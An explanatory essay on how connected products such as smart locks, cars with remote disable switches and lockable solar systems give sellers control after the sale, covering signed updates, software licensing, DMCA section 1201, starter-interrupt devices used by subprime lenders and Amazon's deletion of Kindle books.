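# How Convenience Features Gave Companies Remote Control of Devices People Own, and What This Means for AI Agents

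## What does it mean for a seller to control a device after the sale?

Many ordinary products, including cars, thermostats, tractors, doorbells, phones and some refrigerators, now contain a small computer and a connection to the company that sold them. The connection delivers security fixes and new features, and it lets owners operate the products remotely. It also gives the company access to the product after the sale, which makers of mechanical locks and 1970s tractors did not have.

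Legal scholars call a device tethered when its seller keeps some control over it after the sale through a lasting technical link. They follow Jonathan Zittrain, who argued in 2008 that people would come to prefer such devices for their safety. A tether can let a company observe the device, change it, refuse it a service, or disable it. Some tethers give a company all four powers, and others only one or two. Disputes over these powers are about who decides what a device does once the buyer has paid. People have had such disputes over phones, tractors and coffee machines. The same question now arises for AI agents that run on a user's own computer. These agents are software that uses an AI model to take actions for the user, such as sending messages or buying things.

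### One lock, from purchase to the end of support

Suppose Ruth pays $200 for a smart lock for her front door. The example is invented, but the lock's main features come from real locks. *Smart Locks*, a 2016 security analysis by Ho, Leung and colleagues, examined the five app-controlled home locks they found in a search of online shops.

Ruth fixes a motor over the inside knob of her deadbolt, installs the maker's app, opens an account on the maker's server and pairs her phone with the lock over Bluetooth. The lock treats the first phone paired with it as the owner's. She taps "I agree" on a long license. Then she gives her sister a permanent digital key, the babysitter one that works on Thursday afternoons, and a plumber one that lasts 24 hours. From that day the lock records who opened the door and when, and sends the record to the maker's server. Ruth finds the log handy, but it also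 lets the company observe her door. All five of the real locks kept such a log, and none let the user choose what went into it.

In the eighth month, the company changes Ruth's lock by updating its software overnight, and the lock starts opening by itself when her phone comes near. She did not ask for this. In the second year, the company moves remote opening into a $5 monthly plan. Ruth does not subscribe, so when she taps the button from her office, the company's server does not pass the request on. The lock still works at the door, but the company is withholding a service.

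In the third year, Ruth disputes a charge with her bank, and the lock company suspends her account. The app can no longer open her lock from any distance. Engineers and lawyers would call this a remote disable, which is a command sent remotely, or a withheld permission, that stops a device from working. Ruth gets in with a metal key because her lock, like all five real locks, still has a keyhole.

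Ruth pays the bill. Four years later the company drops the model and turns off the server. According to *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026), some makers of connected devices send notices and a last update, others offer a trade-in, others do nothing, and some owners never learn that support has ended. Without the server, no app can turn the motor in Ruth's lock. The company has bricked the smart part of the lock. Bricking a device means making it permanently useless through software or by shutting down a server it needs.

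Few owners will experience all of this with one product. Still, *Long-Term Risks of IoT Devices* (2026), a risk analysis of a smart fridge, lists several of the same changes among the long-term economic risks: a company may reduce service to nudge customers toward something newer, switch to pay-per-use, or discontinue the service. These are possibilities, which are weaker evidence than a count of actual cases.

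### How the company gets each power

The account and the server matter most because the other mechanisms depend on them. Ho and colleagues found two designs among the five locks. With one lock, Lockitron, every tap on the phone went to the maker's server. If the user was on its list of permitted people, the server sent the command to the lock over a connection that the lock held open through the home Wi-Fi. A company with this design needs to build almost nothing more to observe, refuse and disable. Its server receives each request, and deleting a name from the list stops that person from opening the lock by phone. The other four locks had no internet connection of their own. The user's phone opened them over Bluetooth and relayed records and permissions between lock and server.

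Ho and colleagues found a serious flaw in the relay design, which otherwise sounds better for Ruth. When the owner of a Danalock revoked someone's digital key, the server sent the revocation to that person's phone. A former tenant or a thief could block it by switching the phone to airplane mode and keep opening the door, while the owner's app showed that the revocation had succeeded. Lockitron's design fixed this flaw, but legitimate users could be locked out whenever the server was unreachable. So the server's power to keep the door locked also helps Ruth revoke keys, even though it looks like a grab for control. Ho and colleagues recommended a compromise in which the lock receives changes over time without a direct internet connection, which keeps revocation working and reduces the dependence on outsiders.

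Changing a device safely requires a signed update, which is new software that the device accepts only if it carries the maker's cryptographic signature. For each update, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret number called the private key. The lock left the factory with a matching public key, stored where Ruth cannot overwrite it. This key can check signatures but cannot make them. When a file arrives, the lock recomputes the fingerprint and uses the public key to check the signature. If even one character of the file has changed since the maker signed it, the fingerprint is different, the check fails, and the lock discards the file.

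A startup check, which engineers call secure boot, applies the same test every time the device powers on. A small program fixed in the chip verifies the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after, and so on up to the full software. Many devices also keep a counter that only goes up and reject any software version numbered below it, so an owner who dislikes an update cannot go back. These measures have a legitimate purpose, because without them anyone who could reach Ruth's lock over a network could install software that opens it for burglars.

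An activation check runs when a device is first set up, and often again after a factory reset. The device sends its serial number to the maker's server, which looks up whether that number belongs to somebody's account, and the device stays on its setup screen until the server approves it. Phones use this check against thieves, but smart home products have often followed the opposite rule. *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices* (2018) describes a common assumption among their makers that a person who physically owns a device should have full control over it, so a physical reset lets a new account take it over. An activation check gives the account priority over the person holding the device, so it locks out an honest second-hand buyer whose seller forgot to sign out just as it locks out a thief.

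The company can also change a lock's behavior without sending new software. A function may sit in the lock from the day of sale, switched off, while the lock regularly fetches a small settings file from the server. Editing one line of that file turns the function on in one lock or in every lock. According to *The PET Paradox* (2024), a company that controls many consumer-owned devices can also make them into infrastructure for services to third parties. Amazon could turn its customers' devices into gateways for Sidewalk, a shared wireless network, because it controlled their operating software and could push an update to enough suitable devices. Privacy technology built into the scheme helped to head off customers' objections. The paper finds the same pattern elsewhere.

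### Why owning the lock does not bring the key

Ruth may paint, sell or destroy her lock, but she cannot make it run software of her choosing, because it only runs software signed with a private key that the maker keeps. The maker has a good reason not to share the key. One key usually signs software for every lock of a model, so any buyer who had it could sign software that every other buyer's lock would accept.

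This is a reason to keep the maker's key secret, but not to make it the only key. A maker could let each owner add a key that works only on that owner's lock, as many PCs allow for their startup check. *Baseline functionality for security and control of commodity IoT devices* (2018) proposes a related arrangement in which updates pass through the household's own control system, so the owner can see them and have a say in them. The proposal is meant for cheap devices that will outlive the companies that made them. The paper concedes that it is unrealistic to exclude all manufacturers from the update process, since premium makers may insist on controlling all of it.

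The case for letting makers keep control is strongest when owners are easy targets, since someone who can install anything can also be tricked into installing malware. *Sovereign Smartphone* (2021) acknowledges that phone makers use their control to protect users from malicious apps and improve performance, but argues that a few companies should not have that much power over other people's phones. It proposes a design meant to keep the protection while letting owners run whatever software they like. The main disagreement is whether ordinary owners would be as safe under this design, which can't be settled just by arguing that people own their phones.

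### What happens when the owner cuts the connection

A cruder option for Ruth is to block the lock's internet access at her home router. Several research teams have tried this on real products. In *Closing the Blinds* (2017), seven devices lost their internet connection while the local network stayed up. Four kept limited functions and three became unusable. *Network Service Dependencies in Commodity Internet-of-Things Devices* (2019) reports a similar failure in a Hive thermostat, although keeping a house at a set temperature seems to need only information from inside the house.

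*Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?* (Lazzaro, De Angelis and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies, measured something slightly different. It checked 41 popular devices for local control, meaning that the app can operate the device over the home network without going through the company's cloud. Twenty-one had none, so they fell short of advice from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that connected devices should keep working if the cloud fails. All three studies tested laboratory collections of popular household products, which are too small to give a rate for the whole market, but each easily found devices that depend on the cloud.

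A finer method is to block only some of a device's connections. *Blocking without Breaking* (Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues, 2021) tested 31 devices by blocking one internet destination at a time and triggering the device's main function at least ten times to see whether it still worked. Sixteen devices contacted at least one destination that the function did not need, and one device contacted eleven. None of the destinations that belonged to third parties, such as advertising or tracking companies, were needed. Some of the manufacturers' own servers were needed and others were not. An owner with a good firewall can therefore block advertisers much more easily than they can block the manufacturer.

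For Ruth's lock, in the version that connects through her Wi-Fi, blocking would work out like this:

| Power | How the company uses it | After Ruth blocks the lock's internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The lock reports each opening to the server | Reports stop |
| Change | The maker sends signed software or new settings | Nothing new arrives, including security fixes; earlier changes stay |
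| Refuse a service | The server declines a request | Ruth loses every service that runs through the server, paid or free |
| Disable by command | The maker sends an order to stop | The order cannot arrive |
| Disable by withheld permission | The lock stops when the server's approval runs out | The lock stops |

Blocking a device's connection to the seller stops a shutdown command from reaching it, but causes a shutdown if the device needs regular approval to keep working. The engineers who write the software decide in advance which method a device uses, and nobody can tell which from the box.

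Local control also has risks. Lazzaro and colleagues found it in 20 devices, and 15 of them were vulnerable to a replay attack, in which an intruder on the home network records the traffic of a genuine command and sends it again later. A badly made local connection makes the owner less dependent on the company but exposes the device to anyone who gets onto the Wi-Fi.

A smart lock doesn't have to give its maker this control. *Distributed Authorization in Vanadium* (2016) describes a lock that never needs the internet, even during setup. Once the owner has claimed it, no outsider, including the manufacturer, can create a key. The owner can still give others access, and the lock can still keep a log, but recovering from a lost or stolen key is hard without a central authority in the cloud. Sharing access can also be harder. *An Architecture for Spatial Networking* (2025) notes that cloud-based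 locks make it easy to let in a short-term guest, while hubs that run entirely at home need a complicated setup before anyone can share access remotely. Makers chose the cloud partly because it was a quick way to build what buyers wanted. According to *Sovereign* (2020), smart home companies adopted cloud infrastructure because it was readily available, though a home's control logic needs little computing and could run locally.

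### Owning the lock and licensing its software

The law treats Ruth's purchase as two transactions. *The Internet of Things We Don't Own?* (Schultz, 2016) describes the older arrangement, in which the thing was property, the sale was a contract, and the seller's control ended once the buyer paid. Patents and copyrights changed this little, because a sale "exhausts" the seller's rights in that copy. For example, a publisher cannot stop the buyer of a printed book from reselling it, although the buyer may not print more copies.

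Software gave sellers a way around this. The maker sells Ruth the motor, the casing and the chip, but only licenses her the program on the chip, under conditions the maker writes. *Regulation through “bricking”* (Tusikov, 2019) identifies these license agreements as the legal authority on which companies control products after the sale. Nest, which makes thermostats, told customers that it would install updates automatically and that, if they objected, "your remedy is to stop using the Product". Nest counted continued use as agreement, so customers did not have to click anything. Fitbit reserved the right to disable access to its service "at any time and without notice, and at our sole discretion".

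Books show the change most clearly because people know what it means to own one. *The End of Ownership* (Perzanowski and Schultz, 2016) quotes Kindle terms that read "Kindle Content is licensed, not sold, to you". By then, Amazon had remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* that customers had bought, after a dispute with a publisher, and refunded the price. Apple has also said that it licenses rather than sells the iPhone's operating software, and the tractor maker John Deere has said the same about the software in its machines.

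American courts have not settled whether software is licensed rather than sold just because the seller says so. In 2016, Schultz found that some judges deferred to the wording of the license, while others gave weight to what buyers expect, especially when they buy a physical object. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Lexmark printer cartridges, that selling an item ends the seller's patent rights in it, whatever restrictions the seller attaches. That ruling helps owners with the patented parts of a lock but does not change the copyright license on the lock's software.

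Perzanowski and Schultz, who are critics of licensing, also report a reasonable defense of it: customers who need only some rights can pay for only those, such as the right to read a book but not lend it. They accept that this sometimes widens choice, but object that most buyers are poorly informed about the difference between owning and licensing, which undermines the idea that they chose the cheaper bundle. The defense is also weaker for a door lock than for a film. Ruth paid full price for a durable object, and it is hard to identify any discount she got in return for the company's right to switch it off.

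### The ban on bypassing digital locks

A determined owner might ignore the license and break the startup check. But in the United States, a separate law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Lawyers call such measures digital locks. Congress had copied films and music in mind, but software is also a copyrighted work, so the ban can reach the code in a thermostat, a car or Ruth's door lock.

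Ordinary copyright law prohibits unlawful copying, but Section 1201 can make bypassing a technological measure unlawful in itself, so an owner who copies nothing for anyone else may still break it. The section also prohibits making, selling or giving away tools whose main purpose is to bypass such measures. The ban on tools matters more in practice because few owners could bypass the measures without help.

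Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing digital locks, but the ban on distributing tools for bypassing them still applies. One exemption allowed people to "jailbreak" their phones, removing the maker's limits on what software runs. Schultz points out that the Copyright Office based it on fair use, a defense within copyright law, and avoided declaring that phone buyers own the software and have a right to modify it.

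Appeals courts have disagreed about how far the ban reaches. In 2004 a federal appeals court refused to let the garage-door company Chamberlain use it against a maker of universal remote controls, ruling that the bypassing must have some reasonable connection to copyright infringement. In 2010 another appeals court declined to require such a connection in a case about a video game. Ruth's legal position may therefore depend on where in the country she lives.

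### The diagnosis in "The Tethered Economy"

*The Tethered Economy*, a 2019 law review article by Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski, combines these technical and legal facts. It begins by imagining a future in which every purchase is as complicated as choosing a mobile phone, and buyers must ask what the service will cost each month, whether the product works with their other devices, and whether they can move their data to a competitor's. The article accepts that tethered products bring the benefits of connection. Tusikov, who shares much of its criticism, gives the example of automatic updates, which are convenient and deliver security patches efficiently.

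Hoofnagle and colleagues counter that the company has a continuing relationship with the buyer, on the company's terms, and can enforce those terms by machine. Without a tether, a seller who thinks a customer has broken the contract must complain or sue, and a judge may disagree. But a seller with a tether can suspend the account first and leave the customer to complain, as in Ruth's quarrel over a bill. They warn that legal rights may disappear in practice when automated enforcement replaces legal process. This seems to be the article's best point, because it holds even if every clause in the license is fair.

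In Case Western Reserve University's *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (2020), Perzanowski defines tethering more narrowly than the definition above, counting a product as tethered when it depends on the company for its ordinary use. He names harms to buyers in functionality, privacy, security and durability. For example, a key lock might last 50 years, but the buyer of a smart lock can't judge how long it will last. In 2024 Consumer Reports and 16 other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to make companies print a guaranteed minimum support time on the package.

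Hoofnagle and colleagues also argue that tethering harms the market as a whole, comparing tethered customers to captives in an amusement park who must buy what the park sells. Economic theory gives this some support. A company that sells durable goods competes with its own old products, because a satisfied owner doesn't need the new model. A tether lets the company make those old products worse. *Tethered Durable Goods and Installed Base Degradation via Software Updates* (Shankar, 2024) models a monopolist that releases a new version and decides whether to degrade or retire the units it has already sold. How often companies do this, and how much competition restrains them, are empirical questions. The amusement park comparison fits only where switching is expensive. Ruth could go back to an ordinary deadbolt for a few dollars, but a farmer with a combine harvester has no such inexpensive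 alternative.

Perzanowski suggests that buyers should be able to disconnect their devices from the company, since the company can already cut buyers off. Such a right would do little for buyers of products that weren't designed to work on their own. In the 2017 test of seven devices, buyers who used it would have kept limited functions in four and none in the other three.

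## How did cars come to have remote off switches?

When Ruth's smart lock stops responding to its app, she can still use her metal key. Recent cars have no such fallback, and many people need a car to get to work or to a doctor. Several groups have nevertheless wanted cars that a person or an automated system can stop. Carmakers wanted to defeat thieves, lenders wanted borrowers to pay on time, and Congress wanted to keep drunk drivers off the road. People often confuse the resulting switches, which differ in who controls them and what the owner agreed to.

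### OnStar and the stolen car

General Motors sells a subscription service called OnStar, which connects a car to a call center over the cellular network. Since 1996 its operators have been able to locate a subscriber's stolen car by satellite and tell the police where it is. Automotive Fleet's *New OnStar Capability to Assist in Stolen Vehicle Recovery* (2007) reported that GM had demonstrated a prototype that also slowed the car. A year later GM launched the feature, called Stolen Vehicle Slowdown, on more than a million vehicles of the 2009 model year.

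GM described the procedure in its launch press release, *New technology will assist public safety officials in OnStar stolen vehicle cases* (2008). The owner reports the theft to the police and then calls OnStar. An operator finds the car and gives its position only to the police. When officers can see the car and judge that conditions are safe, they ask the operator to slow it. OnStar then sends a signal that reduces engine power until the car is down to idle speed, while the power steering and brakes keep working.

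GM presented this mainly as a way to end car chases, citing federal statistics of 30,000 police chases a year and about 300 deaths. A police union official quoted in the release said a chase used to end only when the officer gave up, the driver stopped or somebody crashed. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely* (2007) that he was not sure stopping cars remotely was a good idea.

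GM and the police seem to have used the feature rarely. According to *OnStar celebrates five years of stolen vehicle slowdowns* (2013), an article on Cars.com, GM counted nearly 250 cases over five years in which it had helped to stop a thief, or about 50 a year. At launch, OnStar was getting about 700 requests a month for help with stolen cars. Many of those cars were too old to have the feature, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but most recoveries evidently needed only the car's location. The small number is also consistent with GM keeping to the narrow conditions it had announced.

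An OnStar operator uses this switch after a report from the owner and a request from the police. Subscribers got the slowdown by default, but GM let them opt out at any time and keep the rest of the service. Nest gave its thermostat customers less choice, since they had to accept updates or stop using the product. GM has since added a Remote Ignition Block, which keeps the engine from restarting once someone has turned it off (GM, *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*).

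### Ford's Start Inhibit

Ford gives owners a switch of this second kind, called Start Inhibit. Many thieves no longer need the owner's key, because they can clone it with equipment bought online or reprogram the vehicle's computer to accept another one. Once the owner turns on Start Inhibit with a slider in Ford's phone app, the vehicle will not start, even with a genuine key inside. The block stays until the owner moves the slider back or a driver types a one-time six-digit code from the app into the center screen. An owner who has lost the phone can call Ford, where an agent checks the caller's identity and helps lift the block.

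Ford says that if the engine is running when the owner activates Start Inhibit, the vehicle keeps running until the driver turns it off, and the feature then blocks the next start. A thief on the highway can therefore keep driving, whereas GM's slowdown feature can slow a stolen car while it is moving.

After a theft, the owner files a police report and calls Ford's call center. An agent confirms the report with the police, starts tracking the vehicle, disables factory reset so the thief can't use it to hinder the search, and passes the location to officers. Ford's own instructions rule out a slowdown like OnStar's, although one news report seems to describe one. Williams writes in *Ford adds security features, teams up with police*, an Associated Press report, that the call center and the police use Start Inhibit to "shut down the engine" and find where the truck stopped.

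Carscoops' *Ford Put Its Kill Switch Behind A $7.99 A Month Paywall*, published in July 2026, mostly criticizes the price. Ford includes the first year, then charges $7.99 a month for a package containing the kill switch, theft alerts and the recovery service. As of 2026, Ford offers the package on select F-150, Super Duty and Lightning pickups from 2024 onward, and on the Expedition, Bronco Sport and Mustang Mach-E from 2026 onward.

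People other than the owner can use the switch. Anyone the owner has invited to the app has the same access, so a separated spouse who is still on the account could strand the other. Ford's call center can use it too. Ford told Carscoops that the feature "isn't linked directly to authorities", but that its call center will activate it if the police ask, once it has a verified theft report. Ford can also reach many vehicles at once. When it found a bug in the version it sells to businesses, it suspended the commands to block and unblock, and released every vehicle that customers had blocked. Ford did this to get its customers' trucks moving again, but it didn't need their permission.

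To use these features, the owner agrees to let Ford collect data that include the vehicle's location and ignition state. Owners can turn the connection off in the vehicle's settings, which also turns off Start Inhibit. However, Ford's Canadian site notes that its recovery service disables the factory reset and the connectivity settings while it is active. Otherwise, a thief could disconnect the truck. Like the activation check on a phone, this design gives the account holder priority over the person in the driver's seat.

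It's hard to tell how many thefts Start Inhibit prevents. Williams cites an insurance industry analysis showing that US vehicle thefts fell 23 percent in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but that figure covers all makes, most of which lack such a feature. The tracking and the block also need a cellular signal, and Ford concedes that its call center loses track of a vehicle if somebody tampers with the connection.

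### Starter-interrupt devices

Lenders adopted remote off switches before carmakers did, using a cruder method. Their starter-interrupt devices contain a relay, an electrically controlled switch, which an installer wires into the circuit that carries the start signal from the ignition to the starter motor. The car starts normally while the relay is closed, but turning the key does nothing while it is open. The starter motor runs only until the engine catches, so opening the relay should not affect a running engine.

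Early starter-interrupt devices did not need a connection. F&I and Showroom's *Dealers and Lenders Use Starter-Interrupt Devices to Reduce Risk* (2004) describes a keypad in the dashboard that accepted a code from the lender. If the driver missed a payment, the code stopped working. Because the car needed a working code to start, the driver could not have prevented the shutoff by cutting a connection. Later versions added a cellular link and satellite positioning, so the lender could also track the car and send a command to stop it from starting. Many beep as a payment comes due. According to CBS News, lenders could shut off a car when its owner was one day late.

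In KCUR's 2014 public radio report *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make The Loan Payment?*, auto finance lawyer Thomas Hudson says he first heard of remote off switches in 1997. Their main users then were "buy here, pay here" dealers, who sell used cars and lend buyers the money themselves, largely to people with poor credit. By 2014, about two million American vehicles had the switches, according to a New York Times figure that KCUR cites. Newser's *Lenders Shutting Off Cars Over Missed Payments* (2014), which summarizes the same Times story, adds that lenders used them in a quarter of subprime car loans, which go to people with low credit scores.

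More recent numbers are less reliable. Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts*, an undated article about solar loans, puts the share at 70 percent of American subprime car borrowers. That would be a huge increase on the 2014 figure, and the article mentions the number only in passing. The devices first spread among buy-here-pay-here dealers, and the Federal Reserve's *Subprime Auto Lending* (2026) finds that loans held by these dealers rose from about $10 billion in early 2018 to about $32 billion in late 2025. But not all the cars bought with these loans have devices, and other lenders use them too.

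### What borrowers reported, and what lenders answered

T. Candice Smith reported losing control of her car when it shut off on a Las Vegas freeway, and she blamed the lender's device. The lender said the device cannot stop a car in operation, and reached a confidential settlement with her. Other borrowers told the Times that lenders had disabled their cars when they were only a few days behind on payments, or when they needed medical care. Atta Krah (2016), in the *Iowa Law Review*, cites a mother whose car a lender shut off while she was driving her asthmatic daughter to an emergency room. In another case, a lender used the device to find and repossess the car of a woman who had left her abusive husband for a shelter, and she feared that he would learn her location from the tow truck company.

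These are individual accounts, and some conflict with how a starter interrupt works. Better evidence comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), it sued a company that collected loans for a chain of buy-here-pay-here dealers in the Southeast. PYMNTS's *CFPB Files Lawsuit Against Auto Loan-Servicer USASF Servicing* reports allegations that the company wrongfully disabled cars at least 7,500 times and sounded more than 71,000 warning tones, affecting borrowers who were not in default or were already talking to the company about paying. USASF went bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so nobody tested these numbers in court. According to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing LLC*, a judge found the company liable in 2024, awarded $32.6 million in relief to consumers and imposed a $10 million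 penalty. The relief also covers improper insurance charges and wrongful repossessions. insideARM's *CFPB Focuses on Junk Fees, Credit Reporting, and COVID-19 Relief Funds* reports that the regulator's examiners found other loan servicers activating devices against people who were not behind on payments.

Hudson gave the lenders' reply in Auto Dealer Today's *Better Than Repossession* (2015), arguing that a borrower in default can lose the car anyway, because the lender has the right to repossess it. If the mother with a sick child needs her car at two in the morning, she can get a car with a starter-interrupt device working again with a phone call, whereas if it had been towed she would have to wait until the next day, pay towing and storage costs, and have a repossession on her credit record. He adds that most devices warn the driver well in advance, that repossessions sometimes turn violent,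 and that nobody had verified any case of a lender stopping a moving car.

For a borrower in default, Hudson is right that a disabled car is better than a towed one. The comparison is much weaker for somebody four days late, who would otherwise probably get a reminder letter. Wisconsin's financial regulator similarly objected that lenders may disable a vehicle before they are entitled to take it. The comparison does not apply at all to the borrowers in the USASF case who owed nothing at the time. It is also unclear whether a phone call is enough to get a car turned back on. In 2014 Hudson told KCUR that consumers could do so by paying what was due, which is harder than making a call at two in the morning if you are short of money.

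It is also unclear whether the devices are replacing tow trucks. Snell & Wilmer's *Critical issues facing auto lenders* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Federal Reserve's research, notes that many buy-here-pay-here dealers fit satellite trackers to the cars they sell. About 5 percent of these dealers' loan balances were in active repossession in the third quarter of 2025, compared with less than half a percent for traditional lenders. Their customers are riskier, but their delinquency rate was only 2.65 times that of traditional lenders, while their active repossession rate was more than 16 times as high. A device that can locate a car makes the car easier to tow as well as to disable.

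The lender controls this switch, and so can anyone who gets into the lender's system. In 2010, a former employee of the dealership Texas Auto Center disabled its customers' cars. Borrowers signed for the device, and most states allowed it as long as lenders disclosed it, although a few had passed limits by 2018 (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Late payment a kill switch can strand you and your car*). But subprime lenders made the device a condition of the loan, and the Federal Reserve thinks many of these borrowers would have struggled to get credit elsewhere, so refusing the device could mean going without a car.

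### Does a lockable device make credit cheaper? A trial in Uganda

Lenders also argue that the devices let them lend to people they would otherwise refuse. The best test of this idea is *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021), a study in Uganda conducted with Fenix International, which sold small solar home systems on credit. A typical system powered a few lamps, a radio and phone chargers. If a customer missed a payment, the battery stopped supplying electricity until the next payment arrived. Fenix also offered cash loans for school fees to customers who had paid off their system, with the same system as security.

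Gertler and colleagues sent text messages to 27,081 such customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested in a loan of about $81. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group could borrow only if Fenix was allowed to lock their solar system for non-payment. A second group got the same offer without the lock. A third group was offered the loan with the lock, but those who accepted then learned that Fenix would not use it. A control group got no offer. All other loan terms were the same: a $13 deposit, then a hundred daily payments of slightly less than a dollar.

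The third group lets researchers separate two effects. A lock might improve repayment by deterring people who expect to default, which reduces what economists call adverse selection. It might also give people who have already borrowed a reason to pay, which reduces moral hazard. Borrowers with the lock and borrowers who got the surprise accepted the same offer, so any difference in their repayment comes from the incentive to pay. Borrowers who got the surprise and borrowers who were never offered a lock both faced no lock, so any difference in their repayment comes from who chose to borrow.

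After 200 days, borrowers had fully repaid 66 percent of the loans with a lock, compared with 47 percent of those without. At 150 days, the average borrower with a lock had repaid 70 percent of the principal, compared with 57 percent without one. About 9 of those 13 points came from the incentive and the rest from selection, although the selection effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In the version published in 2024, Gertler and colleagues report that the lock raised the lender's yearly rate of return by 49 percentage points. According to the 2023 revision of the working paper, the loans with a lock still lost money, because Fenix accepted riskier customers and made bigger loans in the experiment than it normally did. Its usual loans, which also had a lock, were profitable.

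Households also benefited. In families offered any of the loans, 91 percent of school-aged children were enrolled, compared with 88 percent in the control group, and spending on schooling rose by about a quarter per child. The researchers found no sign that the loans damaged household finances. But the median household with a lock spent 50 of the first 200 days locked out and without electricity. Sun-Connect's article describes one solar customer, Harima, who felt ashamed on the nights she spent in the dark, though she had understood and agreed to the terms.

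The trial supports the lenders' claim that people who can pay are more likely to do so when they would otherwise lose something they use every day. Gertler and colleagues mention that the approach might also widen access to credit for American car buyers. But the Ugandan loans differed from American car loans in important ways. Fenix physically repossessed fewer than 5 percent of the systems whose owners defaulted, so the lock was nearly its only threat. American lenders can already tow cars away, so a lock would add less. The Ugandan borrowers had also all paid off an earlier loan. Finally, a family without light for a night can still go to work the next morning and earn the payment, while somebody with a disabled car may not be able to.

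The trial also did not test whether locks make credit cheaper, because everyone got the same price. It showed that lenders lose less money with a lock, which is a reason they might charge less or lend to more people. Whether they do so depends on competition. In the paper's model, a more effective lock is not always better for borrowers. Each lockout destroys something of value to the borrower and gives the lender nothing, so an intermediate degree of lockout can be best.

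*The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing* (Gertler, Green and colleagues, 2025) used a large pricing experiment by a company that sells lockable smartphones on credit. It estimates that access to this credit was worth as much to consumers as a 3.4 percent rise in income, with larger gains for low-risk customers. Under the paper's assumptions, this credit is better than a traditional secured loan for all but the riskiest borrowers. American dealers have most often put starter-interrupt devices in the cars of such high-risk borrowers, so the case for the devices may be weakest for the people most likely to have them.

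### The drunk-driving law and the 2027 rumor

Someone has to decide to use a theft or debt switch, but the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act calls for technology that acts without such a decision. Section 24220 directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets federal safety standards for cars, to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". It has to work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube. A system could monitor how the person drives, measure whether blood alcohol has reached 0.08 percent, or do both. The law includes an estimate that such technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

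The section doesn't require a car to connect to anyone outside it. An off switch could meet the requirement using only a camera or sensor and an onboard processor, with no command from a government office, police officer or carmaker.

The date in the rumor probably comes from the law's timetable. Congress gave the agency until November 2024 to issue the rule and gave manufacturers two to three years after that to comply, so the rule would have applied to cars built in late 2026 or 2027. But in January 2024 the agency published only an early notice in which it asked for information, and it then missed the deadline, which the law allows it to extend by up to three years. Manufacturers' time to comply starts only when the agency issues a final rule, so even if it issued one in 2026, they would not have to comply before 2028.

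The viral claim that the government will be able to switch off cars in 2027 is wrong about both the government's role and the year. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) rejects it. So does Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* on the car site Jalopnik, though he grants that there are enough related facts to keep the theory going. The mandate is still law, and an attempt in Congress to undo it failed.

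Some worries about the mandate are reasonable. In a country where people make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, a detector that judged sober drivers correctly 99.9 percent of the time would still stop hundreds of thousands of sober trips daily. The section does not describe how a sober driver could overrule a mistake, and it sets no limits on storing or sharing the sensor data. If the car has a modem, the carmaker could also connect the detector to it later with a software update. If the standard takes effect, the car's software will control the switch, using thresholds that the agency and the carmaker have chosen. Buyers won't have agreed to this, because every new car will have it.

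### The Bronco that supposedly missed a payment

In July 2026 a viral video claimed that somebody had remotely disabled a Ford Bronco because its owner was late with a payment. *Viral Ford Bronco Shutdown Claim Raises Questions About Remote Vehicle Controls* (2026), from the Texas radio station WBAP, found no evidence for the claim and reported Ford's denial. Ford's list of vehicles with Start Inhibit also counts against the claim, since the list includes the Bronco Sport but not the larger Bronco.

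Still, people had reasons to believe the story. Ford had once applied for a patent on a system that would remotely disable features such as air conditioning and cruise control when a borrower fell behind on payments. The application doesn't show that Ford built the system, but it described the use that the video alleged. Lenders have also been disabling cars over late payments since the 1990s, with devices that work on any make. If somebody did disable that Bronco over a debt, a starter-interrupt device from the dealer or lender is a likelier explanation than anything Ford built into it.

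## What happens to owners when a company changes or abandons a connected device?

A car's off switch is used against a particular driver suspected of theft, debt or drinking. Companies have also taken functions away from owners who had done nothing wrong, usually from every owner of a product at once. Only some of these cases are bricking, though people tend to use the word for all of them. A company can delete something from a device that keeps working, shut down a server the device needs, or start charging for a service that used to come with the purchase. Amazon, Nest and Wink each did one of these things, and their customers' losses were very different.

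### Amazon deletes two novels

In July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted two George Orwell novels, *1984* and *Animal Farm*, from the Kindle e-readers of customers who had bought the books, though the e-readers kept working. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* (2009), a company without the rights to the books had put them on sale in Amazon's store, and Amazon removed them without telling customers about the error. The deletion affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to settlement papers from a later lawsuit.

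Amazon refunded the price of the deleted books, but some customers had lost more than that. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student, had annotated his copy of *1984* for school, and he sued because the deletion had made his notes useless. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* says that the Kindle license claimed a right to alter the service, but that lawyers doubted whether this covered deleting books people had paid for. The AP (2009) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologized a week after the deletion, calling it "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles".

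Amazon settled that September and promised not to remotely delete or modify works on Kindles bought and used in the United States. TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) printed the text of the promise. Amazon may still delete a work if the customer consents, if the customer asks for a refund or fails to pay, if a court or regulator orders it, or if deletion is reasonably necessary to protect the customer, the device or the network, for example from malicious code. Amazon also offered affected customers their books back or $30.

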